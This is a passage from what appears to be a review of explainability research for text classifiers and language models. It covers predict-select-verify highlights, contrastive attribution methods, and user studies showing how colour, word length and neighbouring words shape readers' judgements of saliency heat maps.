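A selector could provide real summaries if it never had access to the task during training, but in 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model with such a selector. Summaries also work poorly for some tasks. When a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the important words depend on the comparison, so it is hard to shorten either sentence without comparing them first. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore designed predict-select-verify, a procedure for highlights read as evidence, in which the model makes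 its decision from the full text before the highlights are selected.

Their list is harder to apply to heat maps, which have no agreed sequence of steps behind them. They suggest treating a heat map as a set of claims about which of two tokens mattered more. If someone uses a cut-off to turn the heat map into highlights, readers may take the highlighted tokens as evidence without assuming that they are sufficient.

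### Whose expectations count

Jacovi and Goldberg arrived at the eight claims by reasoning, without asking readers what they assumed. The list may contain readings that hardly anyone has, and it leaves out some that people probably do have. It does not include the claim that the decision would have been different without a marked word, or that the word favoured the chosen category over a particular alternative. Someone who sees "Bitcoin" marked in a message from the spam folder could easily assume either.

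Expectations also vary between people and tasks, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A student disputing an AI-text detector's verdict may assume that the detector used only the marked sentences, while its developer may know that they are only supporting examples. The same highlight is then aligned for the developer and misaligned for the student, so alignment depends on the reader as well as the method. Readers may also be easier to influence than the proposal assumes. A caption such as "These words alone gave the same result, but other words may have mattered" might correct the student's reading without any change to the model, though people may not read or remember it.

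Jacovi and Goldberg describe aligned faithfulness as a matter of degree but give no way to measure it. They distinguish it from how well people can predict a model's decisions, because a prediction test will not necessarily expose a dominant selector. Someone who believes that "disappointed" makes reviews negative will predict many labels correctly. A direct measure would have to record which claims readers attach to a highlight and check whether the method guarantees those claims. Jacovi and other colleagues later asked instead whether a reader's belief holds up in new cases.

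Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding raises the question of whether misleading explanations can be defined without reference to readers. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that they could not name the property that makes Trojan explanations undesirable, since the problem depends on what people find unintuitive. The definition of encoding captures much of the problem with two probabilities and no assumptions about people, including the examples of "The soup", the marked full stop and the word "disappointed". Puli and colleagues describe explanations without encoding as "what you see is what you get".

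Readers could still misread highlights without encoding. A selector that always marks the first ten words is not encoding, because its choice never depends on the text, but readers who don't know the rule may think it picked those words for their importance. Similarly, a highlight on "Mexican" in the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" may involve no encoding, but readers can still disagree about whether the model responded to a nationality or a cuisine.

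Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, locate the fault more precisely. They divide an explanation into *evidence*, which is objective information obtained from a model, and an *interpretation*, which gives the evidence a meaning. In their notation,

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

where E is the explanation, e the evidence, g the interpretation, x the input, ŷ the prediction and M the model. Attention weights, for example, are evidence. The statement that a larger weight shows a more important token is an interpretation, and one that they consider disproved.

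Rizzo and colleagues conclude that aligned faithfulness applies only to interpretations, because evidence has no meaning by itself. In the film review, the evidence is accurate, since the predictor received only "disappointed", but the interpretation that the model called the review negative because of the reviewer's disappointment is false. On this account, the highlight is accurate evidence with an unfaithful interpretation, rather than a faithful explanation that misleads. Faithfulness may then be the only requirement, provided that whoever supplies the highlights also states how to interpret them. Most tools leave the interpretation to the reader, so their developers still have to find out what readers assume.

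Rizzo and colleagues also call social attribution a double-edged sword. People use it to guess what role a piece of evidence played, but it can lead them to interpretations that are convincing and wrong. This is a reason to be careful with the advice to design explanations around readers' expectations. If people expect a model to reason as they do, a developer may find it easier to make the model look as if it does than to build one that does.

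Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that the trouble comes from a selector nobody understands, but they disagree about the remedy. Zheng and colleagues want to keep selection before prediction and make the selector understandable to people. If nobody knows why the selector chose certain words, they argue, accepting those words is no better than accepting an unexplained model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg could answer that people don't need to trust whatever selected the evidence if anyone can check that the marked words produce the same decision.

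Zheng and colleagues tested how difficult selectors are to understand by replacing single words in film-review sentences with words of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". Among the cases where the predicted label stayed the same, the highlights still changed in 34% for one select-predict model and 23% for another. In the first model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

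The researchers then showed ten of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match further patterns of marks to the original and altered sentences. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The sample is too small to rule out that they could predict the selector slightly better than chance. The researchers also did not ask what the students thought the marks meant, so the result shows that the selector was hard to predict, but not which of the eight claims the students would have believed.

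## Highlights built to be read as evidence

Predict-select-verify, which Jacovi and Goldberg designed for highlights read as evidence, changes the order of the steps in a select-predict model.

### Deciding before selecting

The procedure uses the same two components as a select-predict model:

1. The predictor reads the full text and makes the decision, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector picks a highlight h.
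3. The predictor reads the highlighted words alone. The highlight passes if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ. Otherwise the selector has to pick again.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this guarantees the three claims in the evidence reading: the marked text supports the decision, the model picked it after deciding, and it is sufficient for that decision. They do not claim that the marks include everything that led to the decision.

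The selector can no longer influence the decision or make the predictor less accurate, because the predictor classifies the full text before the selector starts. In the restaurant review, a selector could still mark "The soup" to signal "negative", but the mark would fail the check unless the predictor classified those two words as negative by themselves.

### What the check leaves open

The check shows what the predictor does with the marked words alone, but its decision on the full text may have rested on other words. In the earlier review, either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive label, so a highlight of "superb" passes even though "wonderful" contributed just as much. Now suppose the predictor ignores "superb" whenever "wonderful" is present. A highlight of "superb" still passes, even though the full review's positive label came entirely from "wonderful".

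The same can happen with the review of the film about Iran. The predictor might classify the full text as negative because of "Iran", while a selector trained on people's highlights picks "disappointed". That highlight passes if the predictor also classifies "disappointed" alone as negative. The selector didn't cause the decision, but its highlight leaves out the reason for it. Readers who know that the highlight is only evidence won't conclude that the model ignored "Iran", but they won't learn that the word mattered either.

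A default category weakens the check further. The review classifier gives an empty text a score of −1, which is negative, so a highlight of "the" passes for any negative review. It passes only because an empty text would pass too, and few readers would call it support. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise a milder version of this problem. They think "nice" would be poor evidence for the positive label on the book holder even if it passed.

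Like the sufficiency test, the check gives the predictor text with gaps, which may be unlike anything it trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore use models such as BERT, which learn language by filling in blanked-out words, and add randomly highlighted texts to the training data for the task.

Training on random fragments may still not prepare a predictor for the short highlights that people want to read. If the training keeps each word of a 30-word news item with a probability of one half, only about 4 fragments in a million have three words or fewer. Keeping fewer words in each fragment would help. But only someone who can train the model can use this method, and the resulting predictor differs from one trained on full texts alone, possibly in accuracy too.

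### Searching for the words that tip the decision

Many highlights of the same text can pass the check, so the selector needs some way to choose a meaningful one. Jacovi and Goldberg choose highlights that answer a contrastive question. Suppose the model outputs category c and the reader expected the foil ĉ. The reader picks a highlight h that seems to be evidence for ĉ, and the predictor classifies it. If the output is not ĉ, the reader learns that the model doesn't treat those words as sufficient for ĉ. If the output is ĉ, a search looks for the smallest addition, h_Δ, that restores the model's decision:

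h_c = argmin |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

The paper's numbered steps start this search when m_p(h ⊙ x) ≠ ĉ. The "≠" must be a misprint, because the preceding text requires the two to be equal.

The headline "Minister says club sponsor sold shares", which the invented classifier labels Business, gives these results:

| Question | Reader's highlight | Output | Smallest addition | New output |
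|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not Sport? | "club", "sponsor" | Sport | "shares" | Business |
| Why not World? | "minister", "shares" | World | "sponsor" | Business |

"Club" and "sponsor" give Sport 3 points and Business 1.5. Adding "shares" raises Business to 3.5 and leaves Sport at 3. The reader can see both the evidence for Sport, the expected category, and the word that put Business ahead, which a plain highlight of "sponsor" and "shares" does not show.

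The answer can change with the words the reader starts with. If a reader picks only "club" as evidence for Sport, adding "shares" makes the model predict World, so the search must also add "sponsor" to restore Business. "Sponsor" doesn't explain why Business beat Sport, but the search includes it because Business has to outscore every category, including World, which the reader never asked about.

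Someone disputing a decision can use the procedure to separate two objections. If the model does not output Sport for "club" and "sponsor", they can object that it misclassified the evidence. If it does, they can ask whether "shares" should have outweighed those words. A developer can use the addition to see what moved the model away from the correct category, and a person seeking advice can compare both sets of words with their own expectations.

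Jacovi and Goldberg search by brute force, which is manageable when the addition is short. Trying every addition of up to three words from 25 takes 2,625 runs of the model. They also describe an automatic version that repeats the search for each foil and starts, for example, from the longest highlight that gives the foil.

One example of the automatic version uses a Business news item titled "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", which a BERT model wrongly classified as Sci/Tech. Given the body without the title, the model would have classified it as Business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to change the classification back to Sci/Tech.

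Such a result makes the added words look more special than they may be. If h is the longest highlight that gives the foil, adding any omitted word must change the output, because otherwise a longer highlight would also give the foil. In a task with two categories, adding any one of them would then restore the original decision. Starting from words a reader chose avoids this problem.

All the published examples are news items that the model misclassified. In the manual examples, Jacovi and Goldberg chose the starting highlights themselves. In one, the model classified a set of words as Business, but adding "sued" changed the label back to the wrong one, Sci/Tech. The reader learns which word changed the decision but still has to guess why a lawsuit would suggest technology. Jacovi and Goldberg did not test how readers understood any of these highlights.

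*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) presents a later method for classifiers. It keeps only the part of the model's internal representation of the text that separates the decision from the foil (the alternative decision), then measures how much a feature of the text affects the choice between them.

### Whether people's reasons change with the foil

The case for contrastive highlights rests on the idea that people explain events by contrast. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this with 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Some annotators marked the words that explained why a biography described, say, a surgeon. Others marked the words that explained why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people marked each biography for each question.

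People marked an average of 4 words for the contrastive question and 8 for the plain one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question, as Lipton's difference condition predicts, because physicians have medical degrees too. However, marks for different questions agreed about as well as marks for the same question. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

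That conclusion may be too strong. Annotators answering the same question often disagreed, which makes it harder to detect a difference between the questions. Some foils are also poor tests of the idea. For example, "dental" distinguishes a dentist from a psychologist, a nurse or a surgeon, so changing the foil gives annotators no reason to mark a different word. The annotators were also explaining a correct label, not reading a model's highlight.

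Eberle and colleagues found similar overlap in the scores they calculated for models. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, plain and contrastive scores on the biographies correlated at 0.88 to 0.93. For T5, which produces its answer as text, the correlations were only 0.38 to 0.62. With two categories, the plain and contrastive scores were almost identical, since there is only one possible foil. Eberle and colleagues expect contrast to be most useful for models that generate text, where there are many more alternatives.

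### "Barking" rather than "crying"

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". A plain heat map usually highlights the last word, "from", most strongly. This is partly accurate, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to other such verbs. A contrastive explanation compares "barking" with a chosen alternative, called the foil. It highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

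Their formulas replace the model's output for one token with the difference between two. Let q(y_t | x) be the output for the target token and q(y_f | x) the output for the foil. The contrastive gradient for input token i is

g*(x_i) = ∇_{x_i} [q(y_t | x) − q(y_f | x)]

The *contrastive gradient norm* is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It measures how strongly a token affects the choice, but not in which direction. Multiplying the gradient by the numbers that represent the token gives *contrastive gradient × input*, g*(x_i) · x_i, which can be positive or negative.

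The erasure version runs the model again with token i blanked out, written x_¬i:

S*_E(x_i) = [q(y_t | x) − q(y_t | x_¬i)] − [q(y_f | x) − q(y_f | x_¬i)]

This is the earlier contrastive test in a different order. Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg's search, these formulas score each token separately, and nothing checks that the high-scoring tokens alone produce the target.

Yin and Neubig first tested whether the scores picked out the word that grammatically decides the prediction. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" should explain "herself" rather than "himself". For GPT-2, the contrastive version of gradient × input raised the ranking score on such sentences from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 means that a relevant word always came first. On pairs such as "this mouse" and "this mice", it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51. In these pairs the deciding word comes just before the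 prediction, so a method that usually marks the last word scores well anyway. Overall, contrastive scores matched the grammar better, especially when the deciding word was further away. The test measures whether the scores pick the word a grammarian would, but GPT-2 may not have relied on that word.

They then ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student worked on 10 of 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself", and saw 40 sentences per pair, giving 4,000 answers in total. For each sentence, the student said which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability, then whether the explanation had been useful. Each pair came with one randomly chosen type of explanation or none. GPT-2 had predicted the correct word in half of the sentences.

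| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when GPT-2 was right | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrast helped people predict the model's output, but the gain was small. The percentages fit 800 answers per condition, so contrast added only 12 or 13 correct answers to each method. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, contrast raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050). That analysis showed a clear effect when GPT-2 was right and none when it was wrong, but the raw percentages rose mainly when GPT-2 was wrong, so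 it is unclear in which cases contrast helped. When GPT-2 was wrong, students did little better than guessing, whichever explanation they saw.

The largest difference was in how useful students found the erasure maps, which rose from 46.5% to 64.9%. Their accuracy in predicting the model rose by only 1.5 points. Students were not asked what they thought a coloured word had done, so a correct answer does not show that they read the map as a contrast.

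### Newer contrastive scores

A difference score can fail to isolate the contrast when the target is much more likely than the foil. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, ran into this with systems that translate speech. English "curious" has no gender, but Italian requires "curioso" or "curiosa", and they wanted to know which parts of a recording made the system choose one form. They replaced the difference with a relative score,

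p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p̃(t) / [p̃(t) + p̃(f)]

where p(t) and p(f) are the probabilities of the target and foil, and p̃ is the probability after hiding part of the recording.

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.001. Part A of the recording identifies the word, and part B affects only its gender.

| Part hidden | Target | Foil | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
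| A | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The difference score ranks A first because it subtracts probabilities, even though hiding A hardly changes the ratio between the two forms. The relative score correctly ranks B first. If q in Yin and Neubig's formula is the model's raw score, before conversion to probabilities, the difference depends only on the ratio and would be about −0.1 for A and 5.7 for B.

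For English-to-French translation, maps from the difference score correlated at 0.93 with plain maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. Hiding the top 5% of features in the relative maps changed over 70% of feminine forms to masculine, counting only cases where the system still produced one of the two forms. Changes from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because masculine is the default and no particular sound triggers it. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applied the method to more models and changed the gender in 37–47% of examples by hiding 1–20% of the features. Both papers tested the explanations by computer and did not ask people to interpret them.

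A method can also be contrastive without answering a reader's question about why the model chose one category rather than another. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains a classifier by subtracting the internal activity produced by other texts, which the model gives almost no chance of belonging to the target category. This removes activity unrelated to the category, but the reader doesn't choose the alternative for comparison and never sees those texts. Han and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when they delete tokens in order of importance, but part of that advantage is built in because their method discards maps that do badly on a deletion test. Their evidence consists of such measures and selected examples.

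Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes by language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the first wrong token in an answer and a foil that would have led the model to a correct answer, then divided the difference between the two tokens' raw scores among the input tokens. Only about 200 of 926 failures had a pair that met their conditions, so finding a suitable foil was a major obstacle. On tests of instruction-following, coding and multi-step tasks, they could identify the problem from the heat map alone in most of the cases they analysed, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained.

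In one case, a small model was told to describe a trip to Japan without commas, but wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. Its heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had no weight against writing one, while a larger model's map showed that it did. The most common problem Tan and colleagues found was too little weight on a relevant token, which readers can notice only if they know which word should have been coloured. Two of the researchers checked the interpretations independently, but the team did not test whether users without their training would reach the same ones.

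Naming the foil does not settle which tokens can receive credit. A language model takes its own earlier output as input, so a heat map may give credit to words the model has just written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token is eligible, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", but if only the prompt is eligible, it goes to "black". On 120 questions, a model's own output received 29% of the credit and the question 25%. Nguyen warns that someone who sees such a map may wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered, but bases this on an imagined user rather than an experiment with readers.

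A foil can sometimes reduce this confusion. "Le chien est" fits "blanc" as well as "noir", so a contrast between those colours should shift the attribution to "black". But if the foil is the feminine form "noire", the deciding word is "chien", which the model wrote itself, so a map restricted to the prompt could not mark it.

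## Experiments on how important people take a highlighted word to be

A heat map informs readers only if they take its strongly coloured words to be the important ones. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers do this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They coloured the words in short sentences and asked people how important a particular word had been to a model. The answers depended mostly on the word's colour, but also on factors unrelated to its importance score, such as the word's length.

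### Random colours on real reviews

For the first study, Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They told participants that an AI system was classifying the sentiment of review sentences, and that redder words had more influence. Each participant saw 150 sentences in random order and rated one randomly chosen word in each, for a total of 7,500 ratings. In "Great Service, Thanks Don.", for example, the word might be "Don". Participants answered "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?", where 1 meant "not important at all" and 7 "very important", and could also leave a comment.

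Schuff and colleagues coloured the text using random scores instead of a model's. Every word and punctuation mark got a score between 0 and 1, with new scores for each participant. With real scores, a word's colour tends to depend on the word itself. A sentiment classifier would often make "amazing" deep red, so a high rating for "amazing" could come from the colour or from the participant's own opinion of the word. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also found that different scoring methods favour different words and positions, even in artificial test sentences. Random scores remove these patterns, because a full stop is as likely to be deep red as "amazing" is. Schuff and colleagues add that a real model's reasoning may not make sense either, so a strange heat map is not necessarily unrealistic.

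### How the analysis separates colour from other influences

There is no correct answer to whether a word with a score of 0.6 should get a rating of 4 or 5, so the researchers couldn't count wrong answers. Instead, they looked for things other than colour that changed the rating. If readers go by colour alone, a long word and a short word in the same shade of red should get the same rating on average.

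The statistical method they used, an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, assumes that each participant forms an impression of importance, u, on a continuous scale. In simplified form,

u = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant

Each f is a curve fitted to the ratings. It can rise, fall or bend, and it stays flat if the factor makes no difference after accounting for the others. The last term accounts for some people giving higher or lower ratings overall. The full model also lets people differ in how strongly they respond to colour, and includes terms for pairs of factors where the effect of one depends on the other.

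The analysis then estimates where people switch from one rating to the next. In the first study, the boundaries were at −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. Leaving random variation aside, an impression of 5 produces a rating of 4. If the word's length adds 0.5 to that impression, the rating rises to 5 even though the colour is the same.

### What changed the ratings

Schuff and colleagues ran a second and a third study to see whether the results would hold elsewhere. In the second, 25 German speakers were told that the system checked facts, and they gave 3,750 ratings of randomly coloured German sentences. The third used English reviews again, with 60 new participants and 9,000 ratings. Its word scores came from applying integrated gradients to a real sentiment model. This method adds up gradients in small steps between a neutral input and the actual text. Each participant saw three kinds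 of display, so only about 3,000 of the ratings were for the ordinary heat map. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary heat maps.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
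| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |

Colour had by far the largest effect. In the first study, the F statistic, which tests whether a curve differs from a flat line, was 729 for colour and no more than 4.5 for any other single factor. The curve for colour also covered a much wider range of ratings than any other, and rose steadily except at the very top of the scale. This is unsurprising because the instructions told participants what redness meant. Highlighting also attracts the eye whether or not the text is important, according to a 2007 experiment discussed in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*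 (2024).

The effect of word length was much smaller, but it appeared in all three studies. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, which has longer words, they levelled off at around 15 letters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words put more colour on the screen. Every letter in their typeface had the same width, so an eight-letter word had twice the coloured area of a four-letter word.

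Researchers had found a similar effect in word clouds, where a larger font stands for a higher value. In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two words had the larger font. Word length could bias their answers, for example towards "moreover" when "zoo" had the larger font. The bias was real but smaller than people in the field commonly assumed. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a tool that shades notable words yellow, and acknowledges that the tool does not correct for word length.

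Participants also judged colours by comparison with the rest of the sentence. A word got a lower rating if other words were redder, even when its own colour was the same. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because it was a lighter pink than the other words. Such comparisons may also explain why ratings were lower in longer sentences. If the scores are random, a word with a score of 0.8 has the strongest colour 64% of the time in a three-word sentence (0.8²), but only 11% of the time in an eleven-word sentence (0.8¹⁰).

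Ratings in the first study were still rising after 150 sentences, while in the German study they levelled off about halfway through. Schuff and colleagues think participants rated cautiously at first to leave room for stronger colours later. If so, the rise came partly from how people used the scale, and a word rated 4 early on may have seemed as important as one rated 5 near the end.

Capital letters had an effect only in the German study. A word written entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units higher on the scale of impressions than a lower-case word. That is roughly one point on the seven-point rating scale, since the boundaries between ratings were about 1.7 units apart on average, but the estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.048). An initial capital, which every German noun has, raised the rating by about a quarter of a point. Time expressions such as "today" were also rated about 1 point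 higher than punctuation in the same colour, and numbers about 0.8 points higher. The researchers think this is because dates and numbers matter when people check facts.

### When readers substitute their own judgement

The effect of numbers and dates suggests that participants partly answered a different question, namely which words they themselves would have relied on. The first study's sentiment results also suggest this, since strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones in the same colour. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one, often without noticing.

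Some participants noticed a mismatch between a word's colour and the importance they expected it to have. One was asked to rate the red full stop in "Room was amazing." The participant couldn't see why a full stop would be important and chose 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another thought that "best", the only word of a review, ought to be important, but gave it a 2 because the colour was so light. Another participant rated a pale surname 1 and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". This participant described a low score as a lapse of attention, much as Heider and Simmel's viewers gave motives to triangles.

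It may be reasonable to discount a red full stop. Participants are asked what they think, and those who know that sentiment models usually depend on words like "amazing" have some reason to doubt a map that marks punctuation. Yang and colleagues' theory, that readers weigh an explanation against the one they would have given, predicts roughly this. But heat maps are supposed to help people discover when a model relies on different cues than they would. Liu and colleagues described models that can learn to treat a full stop as a sign of praise, and a developer who dismisses a red full stop would miss that fault.

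The random scores made many of the maps look implausible, which may have led participants to rely on their own opinions more than usual. With integrated gradients, the effect of sentiment was not quite significant (p = 0.06), possibly because the maps were more believable, there were fewer ratings, or real scores are harder to separate from sentiment.

### Bars and corrected colours

The third study also tested two ways of reducing these distortions. One replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave each word a bar on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The bars were separate from the text, so long words got no more ink than short ones.

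With bars, word length no longer had a detectable effect (p = 0.38). The original effect is therefore more likely to have come from the coloured area than from a belief that long words carry more meaning than words like "of" or "it". Participants with that belief should have rated long words higher with bars too.

Most of the other effects remained with bars. Ratings still depended on how common a word was and on how its score ranked in its sentence, though Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to prevent the ranking effect. A word's position, which had made no difference with colours in this study, had a small effect with bars. Bars also lowered ratings overall, by about 0.4 of a point. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports a loosely similar result for news. Readers saw more bias in the same statements when highlights marked the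 biased words, and less when they saw a bar. Those marks concerned the text itself, not a model's reasons for a decision.

Users may not want bars, even though they read them most accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study with the help of a model. The model's attention weights appeared as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as a horizontal bar under each word. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the helpfulness of the marked words in systematic reviews as 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Bars also caused the most frustration. The experts found none of the displays very helpful, perhaps because of the attention weights themselves, and five people are too few to establish whether users in general dislike bars.

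The other remedy kept the colours but adjusted them. Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words participants would overrate. For a word with original score s₀, current colour s and other properties x, the predicted bias is

b = u(s, x) − u(s₀, x_ref)

where x_ref describes a reference word in a reference sentence. If b is positive, the method makes the colour paler, and if it is negative, redder. The method goes through the sentence many times in ever smaller steps, because changing one colour alters the rank of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and the rest redder.

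The experiment by Schuff and colleagues gives little evidence that this correction removed the effect of order. They report that it did, because ratings of the corrected maps did not drift as participants saw more sentences. But ratings of the uncorrected heat maps did not drift significantly either (p = 0.26), perhaps because participants saw only 50 sentences with each display.

The correction also introduced new distortions. Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters had significant effects on ratings of corrected maps but not of uncorrected ones, and ratings rose overall by about 0.7 of a point. Word length still affected ratings, though in a different pattern. The choice of reference word may partly explain these problems. It had about 25 letters, but the researchers had excluded words of 20 letters or more from the data for the statistical model. They chose it because its predicted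 importance at a score of 0.5 was in the middle of the range, but the prediction could be poor at other scores.

Even a correction that worked would give different colours to two words with the same score, so a developer who compared them carefully would reach the wrong conclusion. A single correction also can't suit everyone, because participants differed considerably in how strongly they responded to colour.

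### Colours on neighbouring words

People read "New York" as a unit, but most heat maps colour "New" and "York" separately. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how important people think the next word is. They used the same question and scale with 150 Wikipedia sentences, and told participants that the model was deciding whether each sentence was factual.

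One experiment showed random scores to 64 participants, and the other showed 36 participants scores computed for a real language model with SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey" or "Air Force". Their analysis kept the factors from the earlier studies and added the difference in score between the rated word and the word on each side.

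The experiments found that a strongly coloured neighbour can make a word seem more important (*assimilation*) or less important (*contrast*).

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation, for words of medium colour | No significant effect |
| Right, same phrase | No significant effect | Assimilation for pale words, contrast for words of medium colour |
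| Left, not a phrase | Contrast | No significant effect |
| Right, not a phrase | Contrast | No significant effect |

With random scores, a deep red "New" would make a medium-red "York" seem more important, while a deep red word that came before "York" but did not form a phrase with it would make "York" seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues offer a possible explanation from psychology research, which they did not test. People who take in the whole tend to judge a part as more like its surroundings, while people who attend to details tend to judge it as less like them. A phrase may encourage readers to take in the whole.

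In the experiments, phrases mattered and left and right neighbours had different effects, but the side that mattered within a phrase differed between experiments. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. The second experiment also had fewer participants, and several of the effects are weak. With random scores, the p-value was 0.038 for the left neighbour in a phrase and 0.049 for the right neighbour outside one. The patterns held when the researchers changed their definition of a phrase, but those checks used the same ratings. It seems safe to say that a neighbour's colour can affect how people read a word, but not to predict the direction of the effect.

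If words in a phrase affect each other's ratings, one solution is to colour the whole phrase. Sun describes explanations that score connections between longer stretches of text, on the grounds that coherent phrases represent a model's reasoning more naturally than isolated pairs of tokens. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words before it calculates the scores. People who compared explanations made with different groupings rated those with human-made groups the most helpful in 64% of cases. Nobody seems to have checked whether colouring phrases makes people's importance ratings follow the scores more closely, and the words around a coloured phrase could still affect its rating.

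The two Wikipedia experiments also repeated the earlier tests with new participants and different texts. Word length affected ratings in both, as it did in the other three experiments. Presentation order also affected ratings in both, and in four of the five experiments overall. Sentence length had no effect in either. The paper reports that capital letters mattered in both, but its table of results for SHAP appears to give a p-value of 0.71, which would mean no detectable effect.

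Word frequency had a significant effect in only one of the five experiments, which gives little support to the idea that readers credit unusual words with more importance than their scores justify. This is only an indirect test, though, because a word can be common in general and still be out of place in a particular message.

Colour was again the strongest influence, but its lead was smaller with SHAP scores than with random scores. Its F statistic was 581 with random scores, against 22 for the order of presentation, and 19 with SHAP scores, against 6.5 for order. Unlike random scores, SHAP scores do not spread evenly over the whole range of colour, so participants in the SHAP experiment saw less variation in colour. Real heat maps may therefore leave more room for other influences than the experiments with random scores suggest.

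### Experts, everyday users and language models

Overlapping teams ran all five experiments, recruiting crowdworkers or, in the German study, people from a general participant pool. No independent group seems to have repeated them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have included experts and language models, but they tested whether explanations were helpful or convincing, not how important a marked word seemed.

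Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to judge two kinds of explanation from a system that detects fake reviews. One kind highlighted words. The other was a short account written by a language model, using prompts that the researchers based on interviews with ten people about how they spot fakes. The interviewees looked for signs such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. People found the written explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than the highlights, and trusted them more.

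Naveed and colleagues do not claim that written explanations are better in general. Their results also can't show whether readers understood the detector better, because an explanation built from people's own reasons is likely to appeal to them whether or not the detector used those reasons. But they do identify a hard case for highlights. Fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the marked words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. Someone who would normally use their own judgement to interpret a highlight has little to go on.

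Experts may substitute their own judgement too. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), software practitioners rated heat maps that showed which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output. They mostly rated the maps between 3 and 5 for faithfulness and usefulness, and the two ratings did not differ significantly for any given example. The paper takes this to mean that faithful explanations were also useful. But the practitioners could not see how the model produced its output, so they may have rated a map as faithful because it matched what they expected.

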